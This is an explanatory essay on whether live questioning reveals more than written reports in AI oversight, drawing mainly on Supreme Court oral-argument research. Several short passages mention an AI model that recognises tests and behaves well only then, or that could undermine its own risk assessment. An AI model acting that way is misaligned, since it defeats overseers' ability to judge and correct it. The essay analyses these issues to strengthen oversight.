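# Does live questioning reveal more than written reports when humans oversee AI systems?

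## What is being compared, and what would count as revealing more?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means judging whether an AI system is capable, safe and honest enough for the use its developer has in mind. Overseers work in government institutes, companies that buy AI, research groups and the developers themselves, and they do most of their work by reading. They can also ask questions, as doctors, employers and examiners do every day, either by typing to the system or by sitting down with the engineers who built it. The issue is whether asking tells overseers anything that reading did not.

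Here, the *overseer* is the person or body that must reach a judgement, and the *respondent* is whoever answers the overseer's questions. A *written report* is a document finished before the overseer reads it. *Live questioning* is an exchange in which the overseer chooses each question after hearing the earlier answers. A fixed list of fifty questions is therefore not live questioning, even if the answers come back in a second.

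The longest quantitative record of such an arrangement comes from the US Supreme Court, where nine justices read written arguments, question the lawyers and then vote.

### How the Supreme Court decides a case

The Court chooses nearly all of its cases. A party that has lost in a lower court petitions for a hearing, and at least four justices must agree to grant one. According to the Supreme Court's *Visitor's Guide to Oral Argument*, the justices take about 80 cases a term out of 5,000 to 7,000 petitions. The side asking them to overturn the lower court's ruling is the petitioner. Lawyers call the side defending the ruling the respondent, but that word already has the wider sense given above, so "respondent party" will mean this side.

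In a Supreme Court case, each side first files a brief, a written legal argument of no more than 50 pages according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, and then a shorter reply to the other side's brief. Outsiders with an interest in the outcome, including the federal government, may also file briefs. The justices read all of these before oral argument, and their law clerks help them prepare questions.

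In the oral argument that follows, each side nominally gets 30 minutes, and the lawyers spend most of that time answering questions. According to U.S. Courts, the justices want answers to questions that occurred to them while reading the briefs, not a repetition of the briefs. Oral argument is therefore live questioning in the strict sense, added to a written report that everyone in the room already knows.

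In practice the sessions overrun. Arguments averaged just under 90 minutes in the term that began in October 2025, Fritze reported in *Oral arguments are taking forever. Supreme Court justices have had enough* (2026). They run long partly because of a format that dates from the pandemic, in which the justices first question each lawyer in a free-for-all and then take turns in order of seniority. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the arguments too long and was considering changes for the term starting in October 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supersized arguments at the Supreme Court are testing the patience of justices* (2026). Comparisons between decades have to account for such changes in format.

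Within days the justices meet in a private conference that even their staff may not attend. The Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, without interruption. They then vote in the same order. If the Chief Justice is in the majority, he decides who writes the Court's opinion; otherwise the most senior justice in the majority decides. The vote is preliminary. According to U.S. Courts, on rare occasions a justice switches sides after reading the circulated drafts, and a dissent becomes the majority opinion.

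Researchers can see only some of this. The Court posts an official transcript on the day of each argument, and its *Argument Transcripts* page also has scanned transcripts from before October 2000. The briefs and final votes are public too. But outsiders can't see how the justices would have voted on the briefs alone, because the justices never cast such a vote. Justice Samuel Alito told a judicial conference in May 2026 that he inevitably has "a tentative idea" of the outcome before argument, Fritze reports. A case-by-case record of those tentative ideas would settle much about what oral argument contributes, but none is available, so every estimate has to be made without one.

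### The documents and the respondents in AI oversight

The nearest thing to a brief in AI is the *system card*, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one with each release. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the card's length as more than 200 pages, "as per usual".

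An *evaluation report* is narrower. It gives the method and results of a particular set of tests and can come from the developer or an outside group.

A *risk report* is broader than a system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses all of the company's activities, including models it runs only internally. It also covers security controls, the safeguards around a deployed model, and other matters that a system card largely leaves out, and it gives an overall verdict for each of four kinds of catastrophe. For instance, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation at "very low but not negligible". The company expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

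An overseer who has read all of this still depends on the developer for most of the information. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy behind these reports, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic redacted one appendix from the public version of the February report, leaving only a note that it had done so. Anthropic has also written that confidently ruling out one capability threshold takes assessments "more subjective than we would like". A reader may well want to ask who made those assessments and what would have changed their minds.

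The overseer can question the model itself, the developer's staff, or a second AI acting as a critic. With the model, the overseer can follow up wherever an answer seems thin or odd. The staff know how they trained the model, which tests they ran and which results they left out. The critic can look for errors in the model's work or in the documents, and the overseer can question it about what it finds. These respondents have different information and different reasons to slant their answers, so a result about one may not apply to the others. Some AI audits, in which people other than the builders examine a system or its developer, already combine documents with questioning.

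### Measuring what questioning adds

Live questioning reveals more if it provides *added information*, meaning that a prediction or judgement improves when the overseer has both the live exchange and the written report instead of the report alone.

Suppose a research group prepares 100 versions of an AI model and secretly trains 30 of them to leave a security hole in the code they write. An overseer must label each version flawed or sound. The group knows which are which, and that knowledge is the *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the overseer's judgement. Since 70 versions are sound, someone who looked at nothing and wrote "sound" every time would be right 70 times in 100. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs overall, and so it is also the accuracy of always predicting the commonest outcome. Here it is 70 per cent, and a method that scores 70 has shown no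 skill in telling the versions apart. Imagine these results:

| What the overseer has | Correct labels out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "sound") | 70 |
| Written report only | 78 |
| Live questioning only | 80 |
| Both | 84 |

The overseer already has the report, so questioning adds six points, from 78 to 84. Questioning beats the base rate by ten points, but the report alone would have supplied the other four.

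When a statistical model makes the predictions, researchers can measure the same quantity by *ablation*, which means removing one kind of input, usually retraining the model without it, and measuring how much accuracy drops. If a model scores 84 with both reports and transcripts but 78 without the transcripts, their measured contribution is six points. That figure depends on the remaining inputs, so questioning that looks valuable without a good report may look nearly useless alongside one. The model may also fail to use something in a transcript that a person would have noticed, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the transcript contained little useful information.

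A gain of six labels in a hundred could be luck. The overseer who asks questions has also had more time and more material than the one who only reads, so a longer report might have produced part of the gain. To show that the back-and-forth itself matters, an experimenter has to give the comparison group an equal amount of material to read.

### Whose mind does a question reveal?

The overseer's labels can be checked against the truth in the invented example, but not at the Supreme Court. Predictions there are usually about votes. A vote records what a justice concluded, and there is no answer key to show whether that conclusion was legally correct.

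Researchers can use the Court's record to study how much the live exchange improves a prediction of the verdict for somebody who already has the written material. An overseer of AI needs to know how much the exchange improves that person's judgement of the truth about the matter in dispute. The first improvement can be large while the second is zero. Suppose an overseer distrusts one developer, puts hostile questions to its models and fails every one of them. A spectator could predict the verdicts from the questions, but would learn nothing about which models were flawed.

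This may happen at the Court, where a justice's questions can predict that justice's vote without showing which side is right. The reference entry *Oral Argument* describes justices who debate one another "through rhetorical questions to counsel". In March 2026, during an argument about a policy of barring asylum seekers from entering the country, Justice Sonia Sotomayor recalled the Jewish refugees whom the United States turned away in 1939 and asked the government's lawyer, "That's what we're doing here, isn't it?" In Fritze's account, the lawyer tried to return to what he considered the legal issue. Listeners learned more about Sotomayor's view of the policy but little about the law. Alito has complained of "too much speechifying" and too few real questions. Tonja Jacobi, a law professor at Emory University, told Michigan Public that the longer format mainly gives the justices more room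 to address one another and defend positions they already hold.

Still, the answers can matter. Justice Elena Kagan, a few months into the job in 2010, said that argument sometimes "really makes a difference" in working out a case, and sometimes less so. If that is right, oral argument conveys two kinds of information: others in the room learn about the justice from her questions, and she learns about the case from the answers. Only the second kind helps someone overseeing an AI, but counting who asked what mainly measures the first.

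### Where the analogy gives way

At the Court, each party's brief goes to an opponent with the skill and motive to find its flaws, so most of the weak points are already in writing before the justices ask their first question. A system card has one author, who wants to release the product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, but a reviewer is not an opponent with a case to win. The lack of an opponent probably makes questioning more valuable in AI than at the Court, because the document leaves more flaws to find. It also makes questioning harder, because nobody is there to point out when the respondent dodges a question. An AI critic is partly an attempt to fill that role.

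A second difference is what the respondent is talking about. The Supreme Court's *The Court and Its Procedures* explains that the justices hear no witnesses and have no jury, and that they work from the briefs and the record of the earlier proceedings. The lawyer before them argues about law. If the lawyer misstates a statute, a clerk can look it up, and the lawyer's private beliefs do not affect the result. An AI model under questioning is more like a patient or a suspect, because the questions are about the model itself and may concern properties that nobody can look up. The model may also be wrong about itself without intending to mislead, since nothing guarantees that it can describe its own workings accurately.

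In its February report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed little risk of sabotage. To support that conclusion, the company had to argue separately that the model was unable to undermine the assessment, and it examined, among other things, whether the model could tell when it was being tested. Supreme Court briefs contain no comparable section on whether counsel could corrupt the record. But questioning a model has some advantage, because its answer is a sample of its behaviour as well as testimony. If an overseer asks whether it would write harmful code, the reply may be worthless, but the overseer can also ask it to write the code and inspect the result.

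An overseer with suitable access can also put the same question to an AI thousands of times, each time from the same starting point and without the AI remembering earlier tries. This isn't possible in a Supreme Court argument, which happens once and in which the lawyer remembers the questions already asked. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a fault that appears once in a thousand tries, a single question has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. A thousand tries raise that to about 63 per cent, and three thousand to about 95 per cent.

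Asking one fixed question three thousand times is a test, and its results belong in an evaluation report. Repetition becomes part of live questioning when the overseer returns to the point just before an evasive answer and tries a different follow-up, as often as patience and budget allow. A judge questioning a lawyer or an auditor questioning an engineer cannot do this. But if the model behaves well because it recognises the question as a test, it may do so on every repetition.

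## Can a justice's vote be read from the questions asked?

Most Supreme Court advocates believed that nobody could predict the justices' votes from their questions, as Shullman noted in *The Illusion of Devil's Advocacy* (2004). John Roberts reached a different view in an article from 2005, the year he became Chief Justice. He took 14 cases from the Court's 1980 term and 14 from its 2003 term, and found that the justices had asked the losing side more questions in 24 of the 28. He concluded that the secret of advocacy is "simply to get the Court to ask your opponent more questions". Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010) quote that line in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* and test it on a hundred times as many cases.

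Shullman attended ten arguments in the term that began in October 2002, wrote down every question and scored each from 1, for the most helpful, to 5, for the most hostile. Questions to the losing sides averaged 3.80, and questions to the winning sides averaged 2.87. She developed her theory on seven cases that the Court had already decided, then used it to predict the other three correctly. However, two of those three concerned the same California sentencing law, so they were hardly separate tests, and nobody else scored the questions. Shullman also concludes that the side asked fewer questions won every time, although she earlier describes a trademark case, *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue*, as an exception. She warned readers not to generalise from ten arguments.

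According to her notes on individual justices, Justice Stephen Breyer was equally hostile to both sides, averaging 4.0 for each, but he asked the side he would oppose almost three times as many questions. Justice John Paul Stevens was very slightly more hostile to the side he would support. A listener judging by tone alone could not have predicted Breyer's vote and would have tended to guess Stevens's vote wrong.

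Two later studies reached similar conclusions, according to Epstein and colleagues. In 2008, Lawrence Wrightsman examined 24 cases from the 2004 term, half of them ideologically contested, and concluded that the number of questions and the number of hostile questions were good predictors of the outcome. In 2009, Timothy Johnson and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of cases from the 1979 to 1995 terms and also found, after controlling for other influences, that the Court tended to rule against the side it questioned more.

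### Three thousand cases

Epstein and colleagues analysed 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. The justices asked each side an average of about 56 questions, according to a computer count of the transcripts. Petitioners won 62 per cent of the cases. They won 71 per cent of the time when the justices asked them fewer questions than the respondent, and 53 per cent when the justices asked them more.

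Something else might explain the difference. The federal government wins unusually often, for example, and the justices might also question its lawyers differently. To separate such influences, Epstein and colleagues fitted a logit model, which adds up the contributions of several factors to the logarithm of the odds of winning. If *P* is the petitioner's chance of winning, the main version is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − 0.019 × (questions to the petitioner) + 0.019 × (questions to the respondent party) + other terms

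where *a* is a constant and the other terms cover the area of law, the year and whether the federal government is a party. Each extra question to the petitioner cuts the petitioner's odds by about 2 per cent, and each extra question to the other side raises them by about the same amount. The two effects cancel, so what matters is the gap between the two counts.

When both sides are asked the same number of questions, the petitioner wins about 63 per cent of the time. If the respondent is asked the average 56 questions and the petitioner 81, the model's estimate of the petitioner's chance of winning is 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 56). The estimate falls to 33 per cent if the petitioner is asked 125 questions, but that would be very unusual, since 125 is more than three standard deviations above the average. Having the federal government as petitioner helps that side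 as much as a swing of about 33 questions in its favour.

### A strong effect and a weak forecast

Suppose a spectator in the courtroom follows Roberts's rule and always predicts that the side asked more questions will lose. The two sides are asked nearly the same number of questions on average, so it is reasonable to assume that each side gets more questions in half the cases. An even split also reproduces the overall win rate of 62 per cent.

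| Who gets more questions | Petitioner wins | The rule predicts | The rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent party | 71% | Petitioner | 71% |
| Petitioner | 53% | Respondent party | 47% |
| Both situations together | 62% | | 59% |

The rule is right 59 per cent of the time, while always picking the petitioner would be right 62 per cent of the time. The rule fails because petitioners still win more often than not when they get more questions, so knowing which side got more questions is never a reason to predict a loss for the petitioner. Counting words instead of questions helps only a little. The petitioner's win rate is then 72 or 50 per cent, depending on which side gets more words, and the rule does about as well as always picking the petitioner.

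A spectator can learn something without changing the forecast, because 71 per cent is a more confident prediction than 53. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*), which is 0.96 bits at 62 per cent. Once the spectator knows which side got more questions, the uncertainty is 0.87 bits if the probability is 71 per cent and nearly 1.00 if it is 53, for an average of 0.93. Knowing the direction of the imbalance therefore reduces the spectator's uncertainty by about 0.025 bits on average, or less than 3 per cent.

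The size of the gap between the two question counts improves the forecast a little more. The spreads that Epstein and colleagues report imply that this gap has a standard deviation of about 25 questions. In their model, the petitioner remains the favourite until the justices have asked it about 28 more questions than its opponent. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, that happens in about one case in eight. Switching the forecast to the opponent in those cases would raise accuracy by perhaps 1.5 percentage points, to between 63 and 64 per cent.

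Yet the effect of questioning is highly significant, with test statistics above 9 where 2 is normally enough. Researchers use a significance test to judge whether an effect could plausibly be zero, and with enough cases even a modest effect is significant. The difference between 71 and 53 per cent, with about 1,450 cases in each group, is ten times its standard error. In a sample of 100 cases, the same difference would be less than twice its standard error, and many researchers would report that they had found nothing. The difference would be equally useful for predicting the next case in either sample.

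In *Oral Argument in the Early Roberts Court*, Phillips and Carter (2010) studied 57 cases and found that the more words Chief Justice Roberts spoke to one side compared with the other, the less likely he was to vote for it. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only about ten per cent of his voting. His chance of supporting the petitioner fell below one half only when he directed roughly 450 more words at the petitioner than at its opponent.

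Roberts counted 24 successes in 28 cases. If the rule is right 59 per cent of the time, a random set of 28 cases would do at least that well only about twice in a thousand tries. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the choice of cases, or something particular to those two terms, seems more likely.

The questions are also least informative in close cases, where a forecast would be most useful. In unanimous wins for the petitioner, the justices asked the petitioner an average of 51 questions and the other side 59. In 5–4 wins for the petitioner, they asked each side an average of 57.5. Most of this is probably because the totals combine all nine justices' questions. When all nine oppose the same side, they all direct more questions to it, but when they split five to four, the extra questions largely cancel out.

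Epstein and colleagues could study justices individually only for the 2004 to 2007 terms, because official transcripts had not named the questioner before then. Roberts asked the petitioner 5.5 more questions than the other side when he was going to vote against the petitioner, and 1.9 fewer when he was going to vote for the petitioner. Most of his colleagues showed a similar pattern. But Justice Clarence Thomas asked almost no questions, and none of the measures of Justice Anthony Kennedy's questioning predicted his vote, which often decided close cases and was the one spectators most wanted to predict.

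### Tone, pitch and wording

Counting questions treats friendly and hostile ones alike, so later researchers looked at what the justices said and how they said it. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2019) summarises two of these studies. In one, published in 2011, Ryan Black and colleagues applied a dictionary of pleasant and unpleasant words to arguments from 1979 to 2008. A side's chance of winning was about 20 per cent higher when the justices used more unpleasant language towards its opponent. Their model predicted 73 per cent of votes correctly, but it also used question counts and the ideology of the case, so that figure does not show how well tone alone predicts votes.

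Bryce Dietrich, Ryan Enos and Maya Sen measured the pitch of the justices' voices, which tends to rise with emotional arousal. Pitch correctly predicted 56 per cent of votes. In Dickinson's data, which cover a different set of cases, always guessing a vote for the petitioner would have been right 60.7 per cent of the time. Higher pitch may well reflect a justice's feelings, but on these figures it predicts votes no better than the number of questions does.

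Dickinson's own project is the most ambitious, covering nearly 1,400 cases from 1998 to 2015 and every justice except Thomas. Dickinson trained a separate model for each justice on the number, length and timing of the questions, their tone as scored by software, and every phrase of up to five words that the justice used. There were more than 15 million distinct phrases. The models had no direct information about the justices' politics or the lower court's decision.

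| What the model had | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the petitioner) | 60.7% |
| Question counts and lengths | 57.7% |
| Tone | 62.2% |
| Timing | 62.3% |
| Phrases | 64.4% |
| All four | 73.2% |

Counts alone again did worse than the base rate. The full model beat the base rate by more than 12 points, which would mean a transcript reveals far more about a vote than any simple tally, but there are several reasons to be careful with that number.

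One possible problem is how Dickinson tested the models. Each row of data describes a justice's questions to one side of a case, along with the phrases the justice used to the other side. A justice can therefore have two rows for the same case, with the same phrase counts in swapped columns and opposite votes. Dickinson used tenfold cross-validation, which means dividing the rows into ten parts and testing a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The article doesn't mention keeping the two rows together, so a model could have been tested on one row after training on the other, which effectively contains the answer.

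Such a split could raise or lower the score. A model might recognise the case and correctly give the opposite answer, which would inflate the score. But Dickinson used linear models, which might give both rows the same answer because the rows share a lot of vocabulary, and that would lower the score. Dickinson also reports one prediction per case without explaining how two rows became one. Researchers could determine the split's effect by rerunning the test with whole cases held out.

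Another problem is that the models' accuracy varied widely between justices. Dickinson attributes this partly to the amount of data on each justice, but two models with similar amounts of data performed very differently. The model for Chief Justice William Rehnquist had 557 cases and was right 86.8 per cent of the time, while the model for Justice Sonia Sotomayor had 527 cases and was right 52.3 per cent of the time, which is below her base rate. Pooling Dickinson's figures shows that accuracy also differed by when the justices joined the Court. For the eight justices who were already on the Court in 1998, the models were right 77.3 per cent of the time, against a base rate of 61.2 per cent. For the four who joined in 2005 or later, they were right 59.8 per cent of the time, against a base rate of 59.6 per cent.

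So the models had essentially no skill at predicting the newer justices' votes. Those four did show their leanings much as the others did, each asking about two more questions of the side he or she would oppose. The earlier transcripts may have helped the models in some way. For the years before 2004, Dickinson relied on a project that used voice-recognition software to identify which justice was speaking, and for later years on official transcripts that name the speaker. It is unclear whether that change explains the difference, but 73.2 per cent is a poor guide to how well anyone could predict votes on the recent Court.

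Some of the predictive phrases have little to do with questioning. The list for Rehnquist includes the surnames of lawyers who often appeared for the government, and a phrase the Chief Justice uses to announce the first case of the morning. Others are more plausible. It was a bad sign for a lawyer when any justice interrupted with "well", and a good sign when Justice Elena Kagan said "let me make sure I understand". For Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, "would you clarify one thing" predicted a vote against the lawyer and "may I ask you to clarify" a vote in favour. Dickinson thinks the difference almost certainly reflects Ginsburg's subconscious expectations. But among 15 million phrases, some nearly identical pairs would predict opposite votes by chance.

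### Why the losing side gets more questions

Epstein and colleagues set out two theories to explain this small pattern. On the *legalistic* theory, judges apply the law with neutral methods and ask questions to find out whose case is weak. A justice who gets a poor answer asks another question, so the lawyer with the weaker case gets many follow-ups. In another version of this theory, the justice has already concluded from the briefs that one side is weak, and tests that conclusion by questioning that side hardest. Ginsburg suggested this second version to a journalist.

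On the *realistic* theory, justices often behave strategically and politically. They have largely made up their minds before the argument and use it to win over colleagues by exposing weaknesses in the case they oppose. The argument is convenient for this because all the justices have to be there, and a justice who talks through the lawyer avoids confronting a colleague directly. The conference afterwards is short, and a junior justice who waits for it speaks after the senior ones have committed themselves. Epstein and colleagues add that justices may also simply enjoy expressing their views to a large public.

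If poor answers cause the extra questions, the imbalance reflects something about the case that emerged during oral argument. Under the other explanations, it mostly reflects a leaning the justice already had.

In Dickinson's figures, a justice who asked a lawyer's first question later voted for that lawyer's side only about 40 per cent of the time. The lawyer had not yet answered anything, so poor answers cannot have caused the question. All the justices except Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor also waited longer before first questioning the side they would support. At least part of the justices' leaning must therefore have existed before they heard any answers. Once they had started, the justices asked an average of 2.59 questions in a row to the side they would oppose and 2.25 to the side they would support. Poor answers would produce that difference, but so would a justice determined to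 make a point. Separating the two explanations requires an independent measure of how good the answers were, such as the grades that Justice Harry Blackmun gave to lawyers.

The evidence on ideology supports the same conclusion as the evidence on timing. Epstein and colleagues found that the justices tended to use more words with the party they were likely to disagree with politically. Three of the four liberal justices in their sample asked significantly fewer questions of liberal petitioners than of conservative ones, and Roberts, Samuel Alito and Antonin Scalia did roughly the reverse.

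Kennedy's even-handed questioning fits the probing theory, since a justice who sees merit on both sides has reason to test both. The theory may also fit the finding that questions to the federal government's lawyers affected the forecast more than questions to their opponents did. Epstein and colleagues conjecture that the justices respect the government's lawyers, so if even they cannot dispel a doubt, the case is probably weak.

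The votes of Kennedy and Thomas tended to follow the questions that the other justices asked. That could mean that the questions persuaded them, but it could equally mean that all the justices had noticed the same weakness in a brief. Epstein and colleagues also describe how one justice's questions might make others unnecessary. If a justice asks one side 20 questions and exposes the problem with its case, the other eight may have little left to ask that side and may question its opponent instead, even though all nine will vote the same way.

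If justices asked questions mainly to campaign for votes, they should presumably ask the most when one vote could decide the case. Unanimous cases attracted about 8 per cent fewer questions, but cases with close votes attracted no more than cases decided by 6–3 or 7–2. This is weak evidence, because the justices may not know in advance how close a case will be. The order in which justices speak at conference also gives the theory little support. Roberts speaks first and so has the least need to signal his views beforehand, yet he asked about 22 questions per case, more than anyone except Scalia. Alito, then the newest justice and so the last to speak, had the most to gain but asked fewer than five. Two justices are too few to support a firm conclusion, though, and Alito may have asked little because he was still new to the Court.

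Self-expression is the hardest motive to test. Cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times* drew about 9 per cent more questions, as one would expect if justices enjoy having an audience. But those cases were also important, and a careful judge would prepare more questions for them. Epstein and colleagues did not expect their data to refute either theory, and they concluded that both probing and persuading play a part.

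### From questions to speeches

The balance between the two may have changed over time. Between the 1979 and 2007 terms, the number of questions per case rose by only 8 per cent, from 112 to 122, while the number of words in them nearly doubled, from 2,154 to 4,222. The average question grew from 19 words to 35. Epstein and colleagues attribute much of this to the arrival of Breyer, a former law professor who used more words than anyone else on the bench.

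A less innocent explanation is that the justices increasingly use argument time to advocate to one another instead of asking counsel for information. Tonja Jacobi, the Emory law professor who criticised the longer format, and Matthew Sag found this in a 2019 article subtitled *Justices as Advocates*, according to *Computational Studies of Supreme Court Oral Argument*, a page on Sag's website. The justices also often talk to one another in Dickinson's transcripts, where Kennedy alone referred to Breyer's earlier questions 171 times.

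Phillips and Carter tried to measure how much the justices were really asking. Their coders scored 13,329 sentences on a scale from 1, for a plain statement, to 6, for an open question such as "why does this law apply?" A rhetorical question scored 2 and a leading question 3. When Roberts spoke to a side, his sentences averaged 2.19, and Breyer's average was slightly below 2. The most talkative justices, Breyer, Scalia and David Souter, were also the least inquisitive. The scale is a bit unfair to a justice who spends five sentences setting up a hypothetical and then asks a genuine question about it. Still, it is suggestive that how much Roberts said to each side helped to predict his vote, but how much information he seemed to be seeking did not.

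Jacobi and Sag's finding is one reason to be careful about applying question counts from the 1980s to the present Court, and the change of format in 2020 is another. During the pandemic the Court heard arguments by telephone, and the justices questioned each lawyer one at a time, in order of seniority. The new format "reshaped Justice behavior", according to Matthew Sag's website, which describes his research with Eve Ringsmuth and Timothy Johnson. When each justice has a turn with each lawyer, the number of questions depends less on how eager the justice is to ask them and more on the time allotted. A justice also can't interrupt to help a struggling lawyer or respond immediately to a colleague. Question counts from those arguments are therefore not comparable with earlier ones.

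The change to fixed turns could help explain the old imbalance. If the imbalance came mainly from justices competing to influence one another, it should shrink a lot under fixed turns. If it came mainly from justices privately testing a weak case, it should shrink much less, because they can do that almost as well in a turn as in open questioning. The Court has since used both formats in each argument, so researchers can compare them with the same justices, lawyers and case.

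## How much does hearing the argument improve a forecast?

Someone who predicts votes by counting questions uses only the argument, but some of what the count shows may have already been clear from the case file. To measure how much the argument adds, researchers first need a forecast made without it.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that forecasts decisions using almost no information from oral argument. It is a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. The inputs come from the Supreme Court Database, in which legal scholars have coded each case by its parties, legal issue, the court it came from and whether that court's decision leaned left or right. The model also uses how often each justice has voted to reverse in the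 past. For each term it forecasts, it is trained only on data from earlier terms.

The model includes whether the Court heard argument, in which month, and how long ago, but none of the words spoken there. The time since argument gives the model some information about the outcome. The Court's fastest decisions are nearly all unanimous, so a case still undecided after several months is more likely to be divided.

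The 2017 journal version of *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* describes a model that correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 decisions between 1816 and 2015, and 71.9 per cent of the justices' votes. A simple rule that guesses the most common outcome of the previous ten terms would have correctly predicted 67.5 per cent of decisions and 66.2 per cent of votes. Knowing the details of the case and the justices therefore improved accuracy by less than three percentage points for decisions and less than six for votes. Under Chief Justice Roberts, the model's advantage has shrunk over both this rule and the cruder one of always predicting reversal.

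Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reran the model on the term that began in October 2024, and it correctly predicted 68 per cent of votes and 75 per cent of the 56 cases. Without information available only after argument, such as the waiting time, it correctly predicted 73 per cent of cases, which is one case fewer and the same as always predicting reversal.

People who forecast Supreme Court decisions before oral argument have not done better than people who could follow it. Stiglitz recounts a contest from the 2002 term, in which Theodore Ruger and colleagues asked 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers to predict cases in their own fields before argument. Individual experts were right 59 per cent of the time, and the majority view among the experts on each case was right 66 per cent of the time. A model given six basic facts about each case got 75 per cent right. FantasySCOTUS,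 a website that pools the public's predictions, got 76 per cent of the 2024 term's cases right, but its users could follow the argument and the commentary on it, and revise their forecasts until just before the decision. The ten-point difference between the pooled experts and the website does not show how much the argument helped, because different people were predicting different cases and the website's users had much more than a transcript to go on.

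### One model, trained twice

The cleaner method is ablation, which Stiglitz, of Cornell University, used in a study presented at the 2026 conference of the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics. The study covers about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes from the 2010 to 2024 terms. For each case, it uses the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and from outsiders, and the argument transcript. Language models extracted a structured list of features from these documents. The features from the filings include the legal issue, the procedural history and the likely consequences of adopting one rule over another. The features from the transcript include how often each justice questioned each side, how favourable the questions were and who interrupted in what order.

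Stiglitz then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to predict whether each justice would vote to affirm or reverse the lower court. The training cases came from the 2010 to 2023 terms and the test cases from the 2024 term, which avoids the mixing of training and test data that makes Dickinson's results hard to interpret. Stiglitz combined the nine justices' probabilities into a forecast for each case by simulating the vote 10,000 times, allowing for correlation between the justices' votes, and counting how often the majority voted to reverse.

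For the second training run, Stiglitz removed only the argument features. The reduced version was trained for one fewer pass through the data, because with less information it began to memorise the training cases sooner.

| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Model without the argument | 70% | 71% |
| Model with the argument | 74% | 82% |

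Including the argument raised accuracy by four percentage points for votes and eleven for cases. The full version predicted 46 of the 56 cases correctly, while the reduced version, which left out the argument, predicted 40. Always predicting reversal would have been right in 41, so the full version beat the best forecast available without the argument by five cases.

Most of the improvement came from affirmances. The reduced version rarely predicted one and got only 3 of the 15 right, whereas the full version got 7. The pattern was sharper for votes. With the argument, the model correctly predicted 61 per cent of votes to affirm, up from 30 per cent without it, but its accuracy on votes to reverse fell from 91 to 81 per cent. Stiglitz suggests that a model with little information defaults to the most common outcome, and that the argument helps it recognise the exceptions.

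A net gain of six cases is small. If the argument data corrected six forecasts and spoiled none, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they corrected seven and spoiled one, the figure is about 7%. The gain of roughly 20 votes out of 501 looks firmer, but forecasts of votes in the same case tend to be right or wrong together. Stiglitz warns that the sample is small and has been publishing live forecasts for the 2025 term as a further test.

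As in any ablation, the gain also depends on the other inputs. At the case level, the version without the argument does slightly worse than a rule that ignores every brief, so a model that used the briefs better might gain less from the argument.

Hindsight may also have influenced the forecasts. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its training data cannot have included the results. But Stiglitz describes the models that extracted the features only as "frontier" models, and some of those may have been trained on data that included the results. Any effect on their summaries of the briefs would have helped both versions, but an effect on their summaries of the transcripts would have helped only the full version and so inflated the gain.

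The model produces probabilities as well as verdicts, and Stiglitz grades these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and the full version scores 0.17 on votes. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, which is very easy to beat. Someone who gave every vote a 65 per cent chance of reversal would score 0.23. The comparison with the reduced version covers only right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the argument also improved the probabilities.

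### Which justices give themselves away?

The results for individual justices vary widely around the average. In the table below, the column for always predicting "reverse" is calculated from the precision and recall figures that Stiglitz gives for each justice.

| Justice | Always "reverse" | Model with the argument | Gain from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 68% | 86% | Ten points or more |
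| Jackson | 71% | 86% | Ten points or more |
| Gorsuch | 55% | 70% | Ten points or more |
| Roberts | 73% | 77% | Modest |
| Kagan | 66% | 71% | Modest |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | Little or none |
| Barrett | 66% | 70% | Little or none |
| Thomas | 59% | 70% | Little or none |
| Alito | 56% | 67% | Little or none |

With about 56 votes per justice, ten points is only five or six votes, so the exact order of the justices is not very reliable. The extremes are still informative. Without the argument, the model was right about Neil Gorsuch's votes only about 55 per cent of the time, no better than his base rate, so nearly all of the useful information about his votes came from the argument. Stiglitz takes this to mean that Gorsuch's approach to law is too intricate for the case features to capture. Without the argument, the model predicted the votes of Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson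 about as well as those of their colleagues, so the gains for these two more likely come from their revealing their leanings during argument.

Hearing the argument can also fail to improve a forecast for different reasons. For Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, the model already beats the base rate by about 11 points using the case file alone. For Brett Kavanaugh, it does not beat the base rate with or without the argument. His votes may be hard to predict from any evidence, or the model may be relying on the wrong cues.

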